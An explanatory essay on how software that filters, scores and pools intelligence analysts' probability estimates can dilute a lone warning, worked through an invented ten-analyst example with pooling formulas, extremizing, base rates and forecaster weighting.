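# How minority warnings survive when software combines analysts' judgments

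## What happens to one analyst's warning when software combines many judgments?

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgments that a government can act on. *AI and Expertise*, Martin's essay for the CIA's journal, calls this delegation because policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or watch its missile sites in person, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. Some of the service's judgments are warnings that something harmful may be coming, made while there is still time to respond. Analysts disagree about warnings, and sometimes only one analyst sees the danger.

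A lone warning has always been easy to lose in a large organisation, and software adds more places to lose it. Services increasingly use programs to filter, summarise, score and combine what analysts report. These programs can drop or dilute a report even if nobody decided to suppress it. The pipeline is the chain of software and human steps that takes raw reports to a decision-maker.

The argument for using the software is that agencies collect more data than their staff can read. The US agency that handles satellite imagery and maps was taking in 70,000 new data points a second in 2023, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. David Imbordino, head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, told a conference in September 2026 that volume had always been a problem and that AI could let the agency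 triage far more, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Without some kind of pipeline, most warnings would go unread, whether they came from one analyst or several.

### A report on its way up

In an invented example, ten analysts estimate the chance of an attack this week. Nine say 2 per cent. The tenth says 40 per cent but marks the estimate low confidence, because it rests on a single new source. The source says that a military unit across the border has cancelled all leave, and nobody has yet had time to check whether the source is reliable.

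An intelligence service first has to collect the source's words, and it chooses whom to recruit, which signals to intercept and where to point satellites. The NRO, which runs US spy satellites, describes AI as necessary to that work (NRO, 2026). If collection follows what most analysts already expect, a border that nine out of ten think is quiet gets fewer satellite passes and fewer new sources, and the service misses the second sign that would have supported the first.

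Next, the software filters the incoming reports by ranking them and showing analysts the top ones. A filter built to find anomalies may rank the report of cancelled leave highly. But a filter based on the kinds of report that analysts found useful in the past will give it little weight, because the source is untested and a leave roster looks like routine administration. If the filter drops the report, analysts have no sign that it is missing. The report may also reach only one of the ten analysts, in which case the other nine's estimates of 2 per cent don't reflect any judgment of the source.

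The analysts then write up their judgments, and a person or a program shortens them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes in a survey of military systems that developers advertise large language models for drafting concise briefings and reports. A summary of the ten judgments might read, "Most analysts see little risk, though one is more concerned." This is accurate, but it omits the number, the confidence rating and the cancelled leave. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* call for contradictory information where it significantly affects a judgment, but whoever shortens the text must first decide whether it does. Edmondson, writing from inside US naval intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility make restraint harder to sustain, and that the harm rarely shows up as an immediate error.

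Scoring turns each report into a probability and perhaps numerical grades for its source and urgency. The 40 is recorded if the form has a box for it. The form may have no box for the low confidence, or the software may use it to give the report less weight.

The software combines many analysts' judgments into one number, the aggregate score, usually by some kind of averaging. Ten analysts who agree on a modest figure can produce the same score as nine who are calm and one who is alarmed, so a reader who has only the score cannot tell the two cases apart.

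The alert threshold is the score above which a report goes to someone with authority to investigate or act, a step known as escalation. Wood and colleagues, citing the company's own description, report that Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform that merges data from many sensors, can send automatic notifications when user-defined conditions are met. Under this type of rule, a score just below the threshold triggers no more than a score of zero does, and whoever set the threshold did so beforehand, without considering cancelled leave.

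A score below the threshold may still appear on a decision-maker's screen as a low figure, perhaps in a calm colour. People tend to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias, and Wood and colleagues list it among the common objections to decision-support software. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* argues that polished graphics make matters worse, since they can convey a certainty that the underlying intelligence lacks. It also describes platforms that are beginning to let policymakers question the intelligence directly, so some may bypass the analysts' text altogether. A minister who asks such a platform whether an attack is likely this week will be told, accurately, that it is not, and may never read the one analyst's warning.

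Nobody in this story has lied or hidden anything. The tenth analyst's report is still in a database, where anyone who knew to look could find it.

### Why "40 per cent, low confidence" is different from "unlikely"

The tenth analyst supplied two pieces of information, a likelihood and a level of analytic confidence. Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks an event is. Analytic confidence is how well the analyst thinks the sources and reasoning support that likelihood. Under the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts rate confidence high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where they can, what would reduce it.

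A coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and one can hold that figure with high confidence because nothing learned before the toss will change it. Someone who has to pick the winner between two unknown horses would also say 50 per cent, but a look at the horses could change that figure a good deal. The tenth analyst's 40 per cent is like the estimate for the horses. It is the analyst's best estimate today, but a day spent checking the source could move it close to zero or well above one half. Low confidence therefore means that the estimate is likely to change, not that the true figure is below 40 per cent, and the attached note describes what would change it.

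A label of "low" confidence, however, doesn't show which of several things the analyst meant. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) proposed splitting confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much new information would change the estimate. In their first experiment, each part had a distinct influence on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In their second, people with little experience of such assessments could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts. The third part matters most for a warning, because an estimate that new information could easily change is a reason to gather more.

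The 40 per cent estimate can seem lower once it is put into words. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US services, defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45 per cent. On the British scale, 40 per cent is a "realistic possibility", which sounds more worrying. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) reports that people usually take "unlikely" to mean 30 per cent or less, so readers of the American term tend to put the risk lower than the analyst did. Software can also lower the estimate. A program that converted "unlikely" back into a number by taking the middle of the American range would record 32.5 per cent, though no analyst had revised anything.

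The obvious fix is to print the number beside the word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested formats of this kind on 924 people, after noting that people interpret probability phrases differently and often ignore the official translations. The confidence rating needs separate protection. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers will not confuse them. This rule is sensible for readers of the full text, but a summary that keeps one sentence per analyst will lose either the likelihood or the confidence level.

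Analysts as well as readers continued to confuse probability with confidence. A short paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, described US agencies that disagreed on the criteria for confidence levels and an apparent default to "moderate" in most products. An analyst who defaults to "moderate" removes the flag that would have prompted a check. The paper also gives an invented example of a judgment that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, made with low confidence, which is nonsensical because near-certainty needs firm grounds. The nine analysts' 2 per cent needs them too, because it amounts to near-certainty that no attack will come, but it may rest on nothing more than the base rate.

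### Base rates, and two questions in one score

The base rate is how often an event happens in comparable situations. If an attack occurred in one of every fifty comparable weeks, the base rate is 2 per cent, which is a reasonable forecast for an analyst with no special information. At that rate, an analyst who always predicted "no attack" would be right in 98 weeks out of a hundred but would never warn anyone.

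Most alarms about rare events are false, even when the sign behind them is a good one. Suppose that attacks come in 20 weeks out of a thousand, and that units cancel leave before 80 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of quiet weeks. Leave is then cancelled before 16 of the 20 attacks, and also in 98 of the 980 quiet weeks. An officer who sounded the alarm in all 114 of those weeks would be right only 16 times, or about one time in seven. Even so, the sign raises the chance of an attack from 2 per cent to 14 per cent.

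Real base rates are hard to find. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by a US and a British research institute, named scarce and inconsistent data as one of the two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events with AI, because such events are rare and their triggers can be random. The base rate also depends on whether someone chooses to count all weeks or only those in which the neighbour has cancelled leave.

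Evidence on how officials judge probabilities gives the nine some support. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, judging things true that were not. The tendency to false positives is a reason to doubt the 40 per cent estimate, but overconfidence is a reason to doubt anyone who is 98 per cent sure, unless a sound base rate supports the figure.

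In the thousand-week example, an attack is still unlikely after leave is cancelled, because quiet weeks with that sign outnumber attack weeks with it six to one. Whether the sign deserves a closer look is a separate question, which depends on how far the evidence has moved the estimate, how much harm a missed attack would do, and how easily someone could find out more. Here the chance of an attack has risen sevenfold, and a few phone calls about one source might confirm or dispel that rise. This makes the sign a strong candidate for a closer look, even though the alarm will probably prove false.

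A service that applies a single alert threshold to an aggregate score tends to merge the question of what is true with the question of what to check. The formula is designed to produce the best estimate of what is true, and the service then uses the result to decide what gets attention. In the case of the ten analysts, a low score may be accurate, but it also determines whether anybody checks the source. Sending every lone estimate upward wouldn't solve the problem, because the base rates guarantee a stream of false alarms, and people who receive enough of those stop reading them.

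### Systems on the public record

Three kinds of system are known to exist. On forecasting platforms, many people enter a probability for the same question and software combines the entries. US intelligence has experimented with such crowdsourced forecasts. Indicators and warnings models use a list of observable signs that together are supposed to reveal an adversary's intention, and Israel relied on one before 7 October 2023. Machine learning has extended this idea, and Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Raven Sentry, which the US military used to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and a Rhombus Power system that reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The newest kind is AI tools that triage incoming material or draft text.

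In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote that the US and British services had not adopted AI tools for warning on a large scale. Officials have since described a fast expansion in the use of AI. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, check drafts against professional standards, and flag trends for review (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He expected the coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (Semafor, 2026) reports that no human took part in writing it. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology (DiMolfetta, *CIA will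 take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026).

Officials pair these plans with promises of human control. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for all US intelligence services, holds staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov, Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the NSA, said in August 2026 that a human would always double- and triple-check the models' output, though he was speaking of compliance with the law. Such checks apply to what a tool produces, so an analyst who never sees a report cannot challenge its removal by a filter.

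Almost nothing is public about how these tools score and rank reports. The published accounts of Ellis's and Imbordino's remarks do not describe how a tool orders reports, how much weight it gives a lone estimate or who sets an alert threshold. ODNI's directive requires audits and a central registry of AI models, but both are for the services' own personnel. The ACLU of Florida, part of a civil liberties group, lists a few broad uses of AI at the NSA and adds that the public knows little more than that. Wood and colleagues had to infer how the more secret military systems probably work from what others had disclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given service averages its analysts' numbers, weights them by confidence, or leaves people to combine them in discussion. The standard formulas are published, however, and anyone can apply them to the ten estimates.

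## What do the standard combining formulas do to an outlying estimate?

Pooling uses a formula to combine several probability estimates into one. In the invented example, nine analysts put the chance of an attack this week at 2 per cent, and the tenth put it at 40 per cent with low confidence. Common pooling formulas give results as different as 5.8 per cent and one chance in 7,000 (about 0.014 per cent) for these ten estimates.

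### Votes, medians and averages

The crudest formula is a majority vote, which counts any estimate above 50 per cent as a yes and anything lower as a no. Here even the tenth analyst thinks an attack less likely than not, so the software returns "no attack" by ten votes to none, and the result doesn't show that the analysts disagreed.

The median is the middle value when the estimates are put in order. With ten estimates, it is the average of the fifth and sixth, which are both 2 per cent here, so the median is 2 per cent. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest, which also gives 2 per cent. Both results would be the same if the tenth analyst had said 99 per cent.

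Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, count the median's insensitivity to outliers as a merit. They cite the statistician Francis Galton, who collected about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox at an English fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. A few absurd guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed that median. The median also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. If the service takes the mean, an analyst who finds colleagues complacent can lift the score from 5.8 to 10.8 by reporting 90 per cent instead of 40, whereas the same exaggeration would leave the median unchanged.

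Dietrich and List also prove that the median becomes more accurate as a group grows, provided that its members judge independently and that each has less than a 50% chance of overestimating and less than a 50% chance of underestimating. They concede the conditions are very unrealistic. Analysts who have all read the same file do not judge independently, and if an important report has reached only one of the ten, the other nine will probably all err in the same direction.

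When judges are known to lean one way, a service can use an estimate above or below the median, which Dietrich and List call a quantile rule. With ten analysts, only a rule that selects the highest estimate would return 40 per cent. The NATO officials in Friedman's study leaned towards false positives, so correcting for this would mean choosing a value below the median.

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. Nine estimates of 2 per cent and one of 40 per cent add up to 58, so the mean is 5.8 per cent. A service might give the tenth estimate less weight because its author marked it low confidence. At a quarter of the normal weight, it adds 10 to the sum instead of 40 and 0.25 to the count instead of 1, so the weighted mean is 28 divided by 9.25, or 3.0 per cent.

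This discount is harder to justify than it looks. Low confidence means that the estimate may change a good deal once someone checks the source, and it could move up as easily as down, but a reduced weight always pulls the score towards the majority. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) lists confidence, along with talkativeness, among the cues that mislead people about who the real experts are. That warning is about how sure people seem rather than analytic confidence, but analysts may report some of each in a box marked "confidence".

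Another family of formulas works with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 2 per cent is odds of 1 to 49, and 40 per cent is odds of 2 to 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are −3.89 for 2 per cent, −0.41 for 40 per cent and 0 for 50 per cent. If nine analysts give 2 per cent and one gives 40 per cent, their log-odds average −3.54, which converts back to 2.8 per cent, about half the 5.8 per cent produced by averaging the probabilities directly.

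Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds to argue for averaging log-odds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees a monster. Each expert gives the bed they checked almost no chance and splits the rest equally between the other two. The mean of their estimates gives the third bed a 50 per cent chance, while averaging log-odds gives it about 95 per cent, which is far more sensible. Neyman adds that averaging log-odds typically beats the mean on real forecasts.

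It does so because it gives great weight to very low estimates, as if the analysts who made them had checked for the threat. In the ten-analyst example, perhaps nobody has, and the nine may only be repeating the base rate.

Averaging is often followed by extremizing, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50 per cent on the argument that averaging leaves it too close. The usual method multiplies the log-odds by a factor greater than one. With a factor of 2.5, the pooled log-odds of −3.54 become −8.86, a probability of about 0.014 per cent. That is less than a hundredth of the lowest estimate from any of the ten analysts.

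### When is a score high enough to act on?

The alert threshold depends on how much a precaution costs and how much loss it averts. Suppose the precaution costs C whether or not the attack comes, and averts a loss of L if it does. If the probability of attack is p, doing nothing costs p times L on average, so the precaution is worth taking when p times L exceeds C, or when p is greater than C/L. If the loss averted is 25 times the cost of acting, the threshold is 1/25, or 4 per cent.

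The table applies that threshold to each formula. Its last column gives the estimate the tenth analyst would have had to enter to raise the alarm if the other nine had stayed at 2 per cent.

| Formula | Score | Alarm at 4 per cent? | Estimate needed from the tenth analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No attack | No | No estimate is enough |
| Median | 2% | No | No estimate is enough |
| Trimmed mean | 2% | No | No estimate is enough |
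| Mean | 5.8% | Yes | Above 22% |
| Mean, tenth analyst at quarter weight | 3.0% | No | Above 76% |
| Average of log-odds | 2.8% | No | Above 96% |
| Average of log-odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.014% | No | Certainty, to within one chance in five billion |

Only the plain mean triggers the alarm, partly because the group is small. If the service had asked twenty analysts and nineteen had said 2 per cent, the mean would have been 3.9 per cent and nobody would have heard about the source. Adding ten analysts would suppress the warning even if they had never seen the report and knew nothing relevant to it, although consulting more people is normally good practice.

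The threshold matters as much as the formula. At a C/L of 1/40 (2.5 per cent), the quarter-weight mean and the average of log-odds would also raise the alarm, while at 1/15 no formula in the table would. The right threshold also depends on the action, since spending a day checking one source costs far less than moving troops to the border. A service could set a very low threshold for such checks, say 0.5 per cent. But an ordinary week scores 2 per cent even without dissent, so every week would exceed that threshold, and the score would not help anyone choose which source to check.

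### What the right answer depends on

Nobody can tell from the ten numbers alone which score is correct. Suppose the nine all relied on the same file, and the tenth has read both that file and the new source's report. The tenth analyst then knows everything the group knows. If the tenth judged the report soundly, anyone with all the evidence would also say 40 per cent, so 40 is the right pooled answer. If the tenth misread the report, and the unit actually cancelled its leave last spring, the report has no bearing on this week and the right answer is 2.

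*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates the same difficulty with coins. A basket holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Someone draws a coin, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it has two heads. Each sees one flip land heads and correctly answers two-thirds. If they watched the same flip, the right pooled answer is two-thirds. If they watched different flips of that coin, it is four-fifths, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only the forecasts cannot get both right.

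Their partial-information model explains this more generally. Older models assume that forecasters measure one true probability with small random errors, which averaging cancels. In the newer model, forecasters differ because they have seen or used different parts of a common pool of evidence. The pool contains many tiny items, some pointing towards the event and some away from it, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the total of some of the items and reports the probability it implies.

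The best way to combine the forecasts then depends on how much of the evidence each forecaster has seen and how much of it they have in common. If everyone has seen the same items, the forecasts agree and need no adjustment. If no two forecasters have seen the same items, the best formula adds their evidence together and gives a much more extreme answer than any average would. Satopää and colleagues advise averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together and using a stronger method for people who study separate sources.

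The ten analysts fit neither description, because nine have seen the same evidence and the tenth has seen all of that and more. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove a theorem that covers this case. They assume that every forecaster is reliable, meaning that events given a 40 per cent chance happen 40 per cent of the time. A weighted average can then match the best possible combination only if it gives all its weight to someone who knows everything the others know. In the example that person is the tenth analyst, but the confidence discount cuts the tenth analyst's weight to a quarter.

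A service will rarely be sure whether a lone analyst has read a report correctly. If the probability of attack is 40 per cent when the reading is correct and 2 per cent when it isn't, and the chance of a correct reading is q, the overall probability of attack is 2 + 38q per cent. When q is one half, that is 21 per cent. It exceeds the 4 per cent threshold when q is greater than 1/19, so a reader who gives the tenth analyst even a 6 per cent chance of having understood the report should take the precaution.

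Using any of these pooling formulas amounts to guessing q without examining the source. The mean sets q at 10 per cent, only because there are ten analysts. The quarter-weight mean sets it at about 2.7 per cent, the average of log-odds at about 2 per cent and the median at zero.

A formula can also add evidence instead of averaging it. Under Bayes' rule, an analyst's log-odds equal the log-odds of the base rate plus a number for the strength of that analyst's evidence. That number is zero for the nine analysts who stayed at the 2 per cent base rate and about 3.5 for the tenth. Adding all ten numbers to the log-odds of the base rate gives the tenth analyst's estimate of 40 per cent. Adding their average instead, which is a tenth of 3.5, gives 2.8 per cent again.

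The departure also shows colleagues what to argue about. A figure of 3.5 in log-odds means that the tenth analyst considers the report about 33 times as likely to appear before an attack as in a quiet week. In the earlier thousand-week example, the ratio for cancelled leave was only eight. If that ratio applies here and the source is telling the truth, the tenth analyst has given the sign too much weight. The right answer is then 14 per cent, which is well below 40 but still more than three times the threshold.

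Neyman explains that adding the departures is exactly right when the analysts' pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, but it can go badly wrong when they are not. Suppose all ten analysts had read the same mildly worrying report, and each had moved from 2 per cent to 5 per cent. The right answer would be 5 per cent, but adding the ten departures would give 99.6 per cent, because the formula would count the same report ten times.

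The method also depends on having the right base rate. If the true figure were 5 per cent, each of the nine estimates of 2 per cent would count as separate evidence against the event, and the combined estimate would come to about 0.013 per cent. A dispute over which weeks to count could therefore decide whether the tenth analyst's warning survives. A service that wants to add evidence has to record what each analyst has read and which base rate they started from, as well as their probability.

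### Why extremizing buries warnings of rare events

Extremizing pushes an average forecast further from the base rate and is meant to correct a real fault in averaging. If two forecasters watch different coin flips and each say two-thirds, their combined forecast should be four-fifths, but averaging gives only two-thirds. Satopää and Ungar prove that any weighted average that gives some weight to at least two differing reliable forecasts ends up too close to the base rate.

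Many formulas push the combined estimate away from 50 per cent, which is correct only when the event happens half the time. Satopää and colleagues also fixed the starting probability at 50 per cent in their partial-information model, for simplicity, and left other values to later work.

Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20 per cent of days. If forecasters on average say 30 per cent for tomorrow, their evidence points towards rain, and a correction should raise the figure. A formula centred on 50 per cent lowers it, because 30 is below 50. In the attack example, the same formula would lower the mean of 5.8 per cent, even though that is nearly three times the base rate.

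In log-odds, the average of −3.54 is the sum of −3.89 from the base rate and +0.35 from the tenth analyst's report. Multiplying by 2.5 turns these into −9.73 and +0.87, so the report raises the score by about half a point more than before, while the base rate lowers it by almost six points more. Yet the base rate is not evidence that the analysts discovered. If all ten knew only the base rate and entered 2 per cent, the formula would return one chance in 17,000.

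Pushing away from the base rate fixes this. The base rate stays at −3.89, the factor of 2.5 multiplies only the +0.35, and the score is 4.7 per cent. That is above the alert threshold and more than 300 times the score that the same factor produced when centred on 50 per cent. But the margin is thin. A factor of two, which Neyman reports has performed well on real forecasts, gives 3.9 per cent, which is below the threshold.

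In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) worked out how far to push an average forecast away from the base rate when nobody knows how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They looked for formulas that would do well even under the worst possible arrangement of evidence, assuming that each extra piece of information adds less than the one before. For seven forecasters, plain averaging guarantees 25 per cent of the possible improvement over the base rate, and averaging followed by a push away from the base rate guarantees 31 per cent.

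The factor they recommend approaches 1.73 as the group grows. It multiplies the gap between the mean of the probabilities and the base rate. In the ten-analyst example that gap is 3.8 points, so the score becomes about 8.6 per cent. They also show that the best factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. It is one, which leaves the mean unchanged, when they share all of it, and large when their evidence is independent, so a fixed factor is a compromise.

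Formulas centred on 50 per cent remain attractive because they have done well in forecasting tournaments. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) describe one that they rank among the best simple formulas from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied the US intelligence community with forecasts of geopolitical events. The formula raises the mean probability and its complement to a power, then rescales them to add up to one. The power that worked best on earlier seasons' questions was two. In the ten-analyst example, squaring would turn 5.8 per cent into about 0.4 per cent. Tournament scores are averaged over a hundred or so questions, so a formula can score well and still fail on the few where a rare event was about to happen.

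### Giving some analysts more weight than others

Forecasting research suggests that some analysts are consistently better than others, which makes equal weights hard to defend. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than forty ways to identify them and points to recent work in which the skill of the people in a crowd may have mattered more than the choice of formula. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) ranked forecasters on each question and gave those above a cut-off a weight of one and everyone else zero. Crowds of higher-ranked forecasters were substantially more accurate than crowds that included lower-ranked ones. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes a Good Judgment Project algorithm that weighted people by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile and then extremized the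 result.

Track records are usually measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If no attack comes this week, each of the nine scores 0.0004 and the tenth scores 0.16, 400 times as high. If an attack does come, the nine score 0.96 each and the tenth scores 0.36.

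If 40 per cent was exactly right, the tenth analyst's expected score is 0.24 and the others' is 0.38, so the scoring favours the better judge in the long run. On this one question, though, the better judge has a 60 per cent chance of scoring far worse than the others. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around a hundred questions to tell skill from luck, which took its forecasters nine months. An analyst who specialises in surprise attacks may not see that many such questions resolve in a career, and in the meantime some honest false alarms will count against their score.

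Because outcomes come slowly, researchers have looked for ways to judge forecasters sooner, usually by having software measure how far each forecast is from the crowd's pooled forecast. If the crowd is usually close to the truth, people who are usually close to the crowd should be good forecasters.

*Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) tested this on 406 people recruited online, who forecast the same twelve items on economics, politics and COVID-19 in five rounds about three weeks apart. Most of the analysis used the 175 who completed every round. Each forecast was given the Brier score it would be expected to get if the crowd's probabilities were correct. People's average scores correlated at 0.66 with their actual accuracy. Scores from one set of questions also predicted accuracy on another set almost as well as real past accuracy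 did. The published version, *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023), reports that small groups chosen this way, or even single forecasters, came close to the accuracy of much larger crowds.

There is also a statistical argument for scoring forecasters against their peers instead of against outcomes. An outcome is always 0 or 1, so it is a noisy test of someone who said 40 per cent. A crowd's forecast can be much closer to the best available probability. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* found that comparison with peers measured the skill of 894 participants more efficiently than comparison with outcomes did. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) proposes a pooling method for cases where no outcomes are known, which gives more weight to forecasters who do well against their peers.

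Himmelstein and colleagues explain that the method reduces the chance of picking someone who makes large errors but does not make the crowd as a whole any wiser. This matters for a lone dissenter because the software cannot distinguish a large error from a large disagreement that happens to be right. In the ten-analyst example, nine analysts are each 3.8 points from the mean and the tenth is 34.2 points away, nine times as far. The scoring formulas square these distances, which makes the tenth analyst's 81 times as large. If a service weighted the analysts by the inverse of the squared distance, the combined estimate would be 2.1 per cent. If it dropped the most distant analyst instead, the estimate would be 2 per cent.

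How much this matters depends on where the scores come from. An analyst who has agreed with colleagues on ninety-nine earlier questions keeps a high weight when dissenting on the hundredth, if the software leaves the current question out of the calculation. The penalty falls mostly on people who disagree often, including both poor forecasters and analysts who regularly see material that their colleagues don't. The experiment by Himmelstein and colleagues doesn't separate these two groups, because its participants were members of the public who answered questions about share prices, elections and case counts without access to secret sources.

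Scoring by consensus can also change what analysts report. Witkowski and colleagues prove that their version rewards honesty only if the pooled forecast is unbiased, meaning that a forecaster who knew the true probability would expect the pooled forecast to match it on average. The tenth analyst, who has seen a report that the others have not, doesn't expect this. This analyst believes the probability is 40 per cent but can guess that the others will say about 2, and so would get the best expected score by reporting a figure close to 2. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a similar condition, in which people do best by telling the truth if they all think the combined estimate is better than their own, but an analyst with a private source has good reason to doubt that.

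Reputation can have the same effect without any software. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) notes that experts with a reputation to protect may forecast close to the expected consensus, while those with a reputation to build may exaggerate their differences from it. Formally scoring experts on agreement adds to the pressure to stay close to the consensus. Witkowski and colleagues suggest that an intelligence agency could use immediate scoring to choose whom to hire, since it cannot wait for enough questions to resolve. The agency would then be selecting recruits partly for their closeness to the majority.

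Dissenters do better under some scores, such as the contribution score described by Atanasov and Himmelstein, which measures how much more or less accurate a crowd's forecast is with a given person included. The tenth analyst raises the mean from 2 per cent to 5.8. If the attack comes, that shift improves the crowd's Brier score by about 25 times as much as it worsens it if the attack doesn't come. An analyst who raised alarms like this one would earn a positive score over time if more than about one in 26 of them proved right. But contribution scores need outcomes, so they take as long to build up as any other track record.

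In another method, each person gives both a forecast and a prediction of what others will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a version called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgments. Himmelstein and colleagues found that such predictions can be used to evaluate forecasters while still giving them a reason to be honest. The tenth analyst could enter 40 per cent as a forecast and 2 per cent as a prediction of what colleagues would say, and would earn a good score for the prediction without changing the forecast.

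## How often is the minority right, and can software tell?

Most pooling formulas give the tenth analyst little influence, which does no harm if lone dissenters are nearly always wrong. Intelligence services seldom allow tests that would show whether dissenters are nearly always wrong, so most of the evidence comes from forecasting contests, probability theory and AI systems that vote. Much of it favours the majority.

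### A prediction market for intelligence analysts

From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence ran a prediction market on its classified network, where analysts used points instead of money to trade shares in future events. For example, if a share would pay 100 points if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date, a price of 60 points would imply about a 60 per cent chance of a test. The market drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

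A 2018 study compared this market with 41 intelligence reports, each written jointly by several expert analysts. The researchers posted 99 forecasts from the reports on the market as questions. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each one implied. The market's probabilities differed from the outcome by 30 percentage points on average, and the readers' estimates differed by 42. The market had more recent news than the reports, but it was still more accurate when the readers took later events into account.

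The same data are a reason to doubt moderate alarms. Of 35 market forecasts between 20 and 40 per cent, only four came true. Of the 29 forecasts in that range from the reports, one did.

Mandel (2019) argued in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that the comparison had not really tested the reports. The five readers had made their own forecasts before opening each report, and their readings of the reports correlated at 0.52 with those forecasts. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the readers' own forecasts averaged 0.194 and the market's 0.188, a difference that could easily be chance. After they read the reports, their own forecasts improved to 0.150, marginally better than the market. The five readers, each working alone, had therefore matched the market, and did worse only when they had to guess what someone else's prose meant.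 Guessing was hard, as two readers of the same report differed by at least 50 points on 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader.

Mandel also pointed out that people on the market chose their questions, decided when to forecast and got clear feedback, while analysts who write reports usually have their topics assigned. Any of these differences could have produced the market's lead. Mandel concluded that the study neither confirms nor rules out a benefit from combining forecasts.

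In 37 cases in the data, a reader finished a report and then moved their own estimate away from its forecast, and in 32 of those the move made the estimate more accurate. The sample is small, but it suggests that the readers found evidence in the text against the report's conclusion, which they could not have done if they had seen only its probability.

The market's funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited it. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Sixty per cent mentioned bureaucratic obstacles, such as the lack of any office responsible for using the forecasts, and 56 per cent said decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities. One said most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether an event's chance is 20 per cent or 40. Another said readers struggled to interpret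 a probability without the reasoning behind it. Officials mostly ignored this market's forecasts despite its good record, so they do not always defer to an aggregate score.

### Why a majority is usually right

The mathematical case for majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem applies when a question has two possible answers, each person is more likely than not to choose the right one, and their errors are independent. Under those conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows. If each person is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78 per cent of the time, and in a group of fourteen, with ties settled by a coin toss, 94 per cent of the time.

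According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a plain majority vote is surprisingly hard to beat in practice too, partly because it has no weights to estimate from noisy data. But the theorem also implies that if each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

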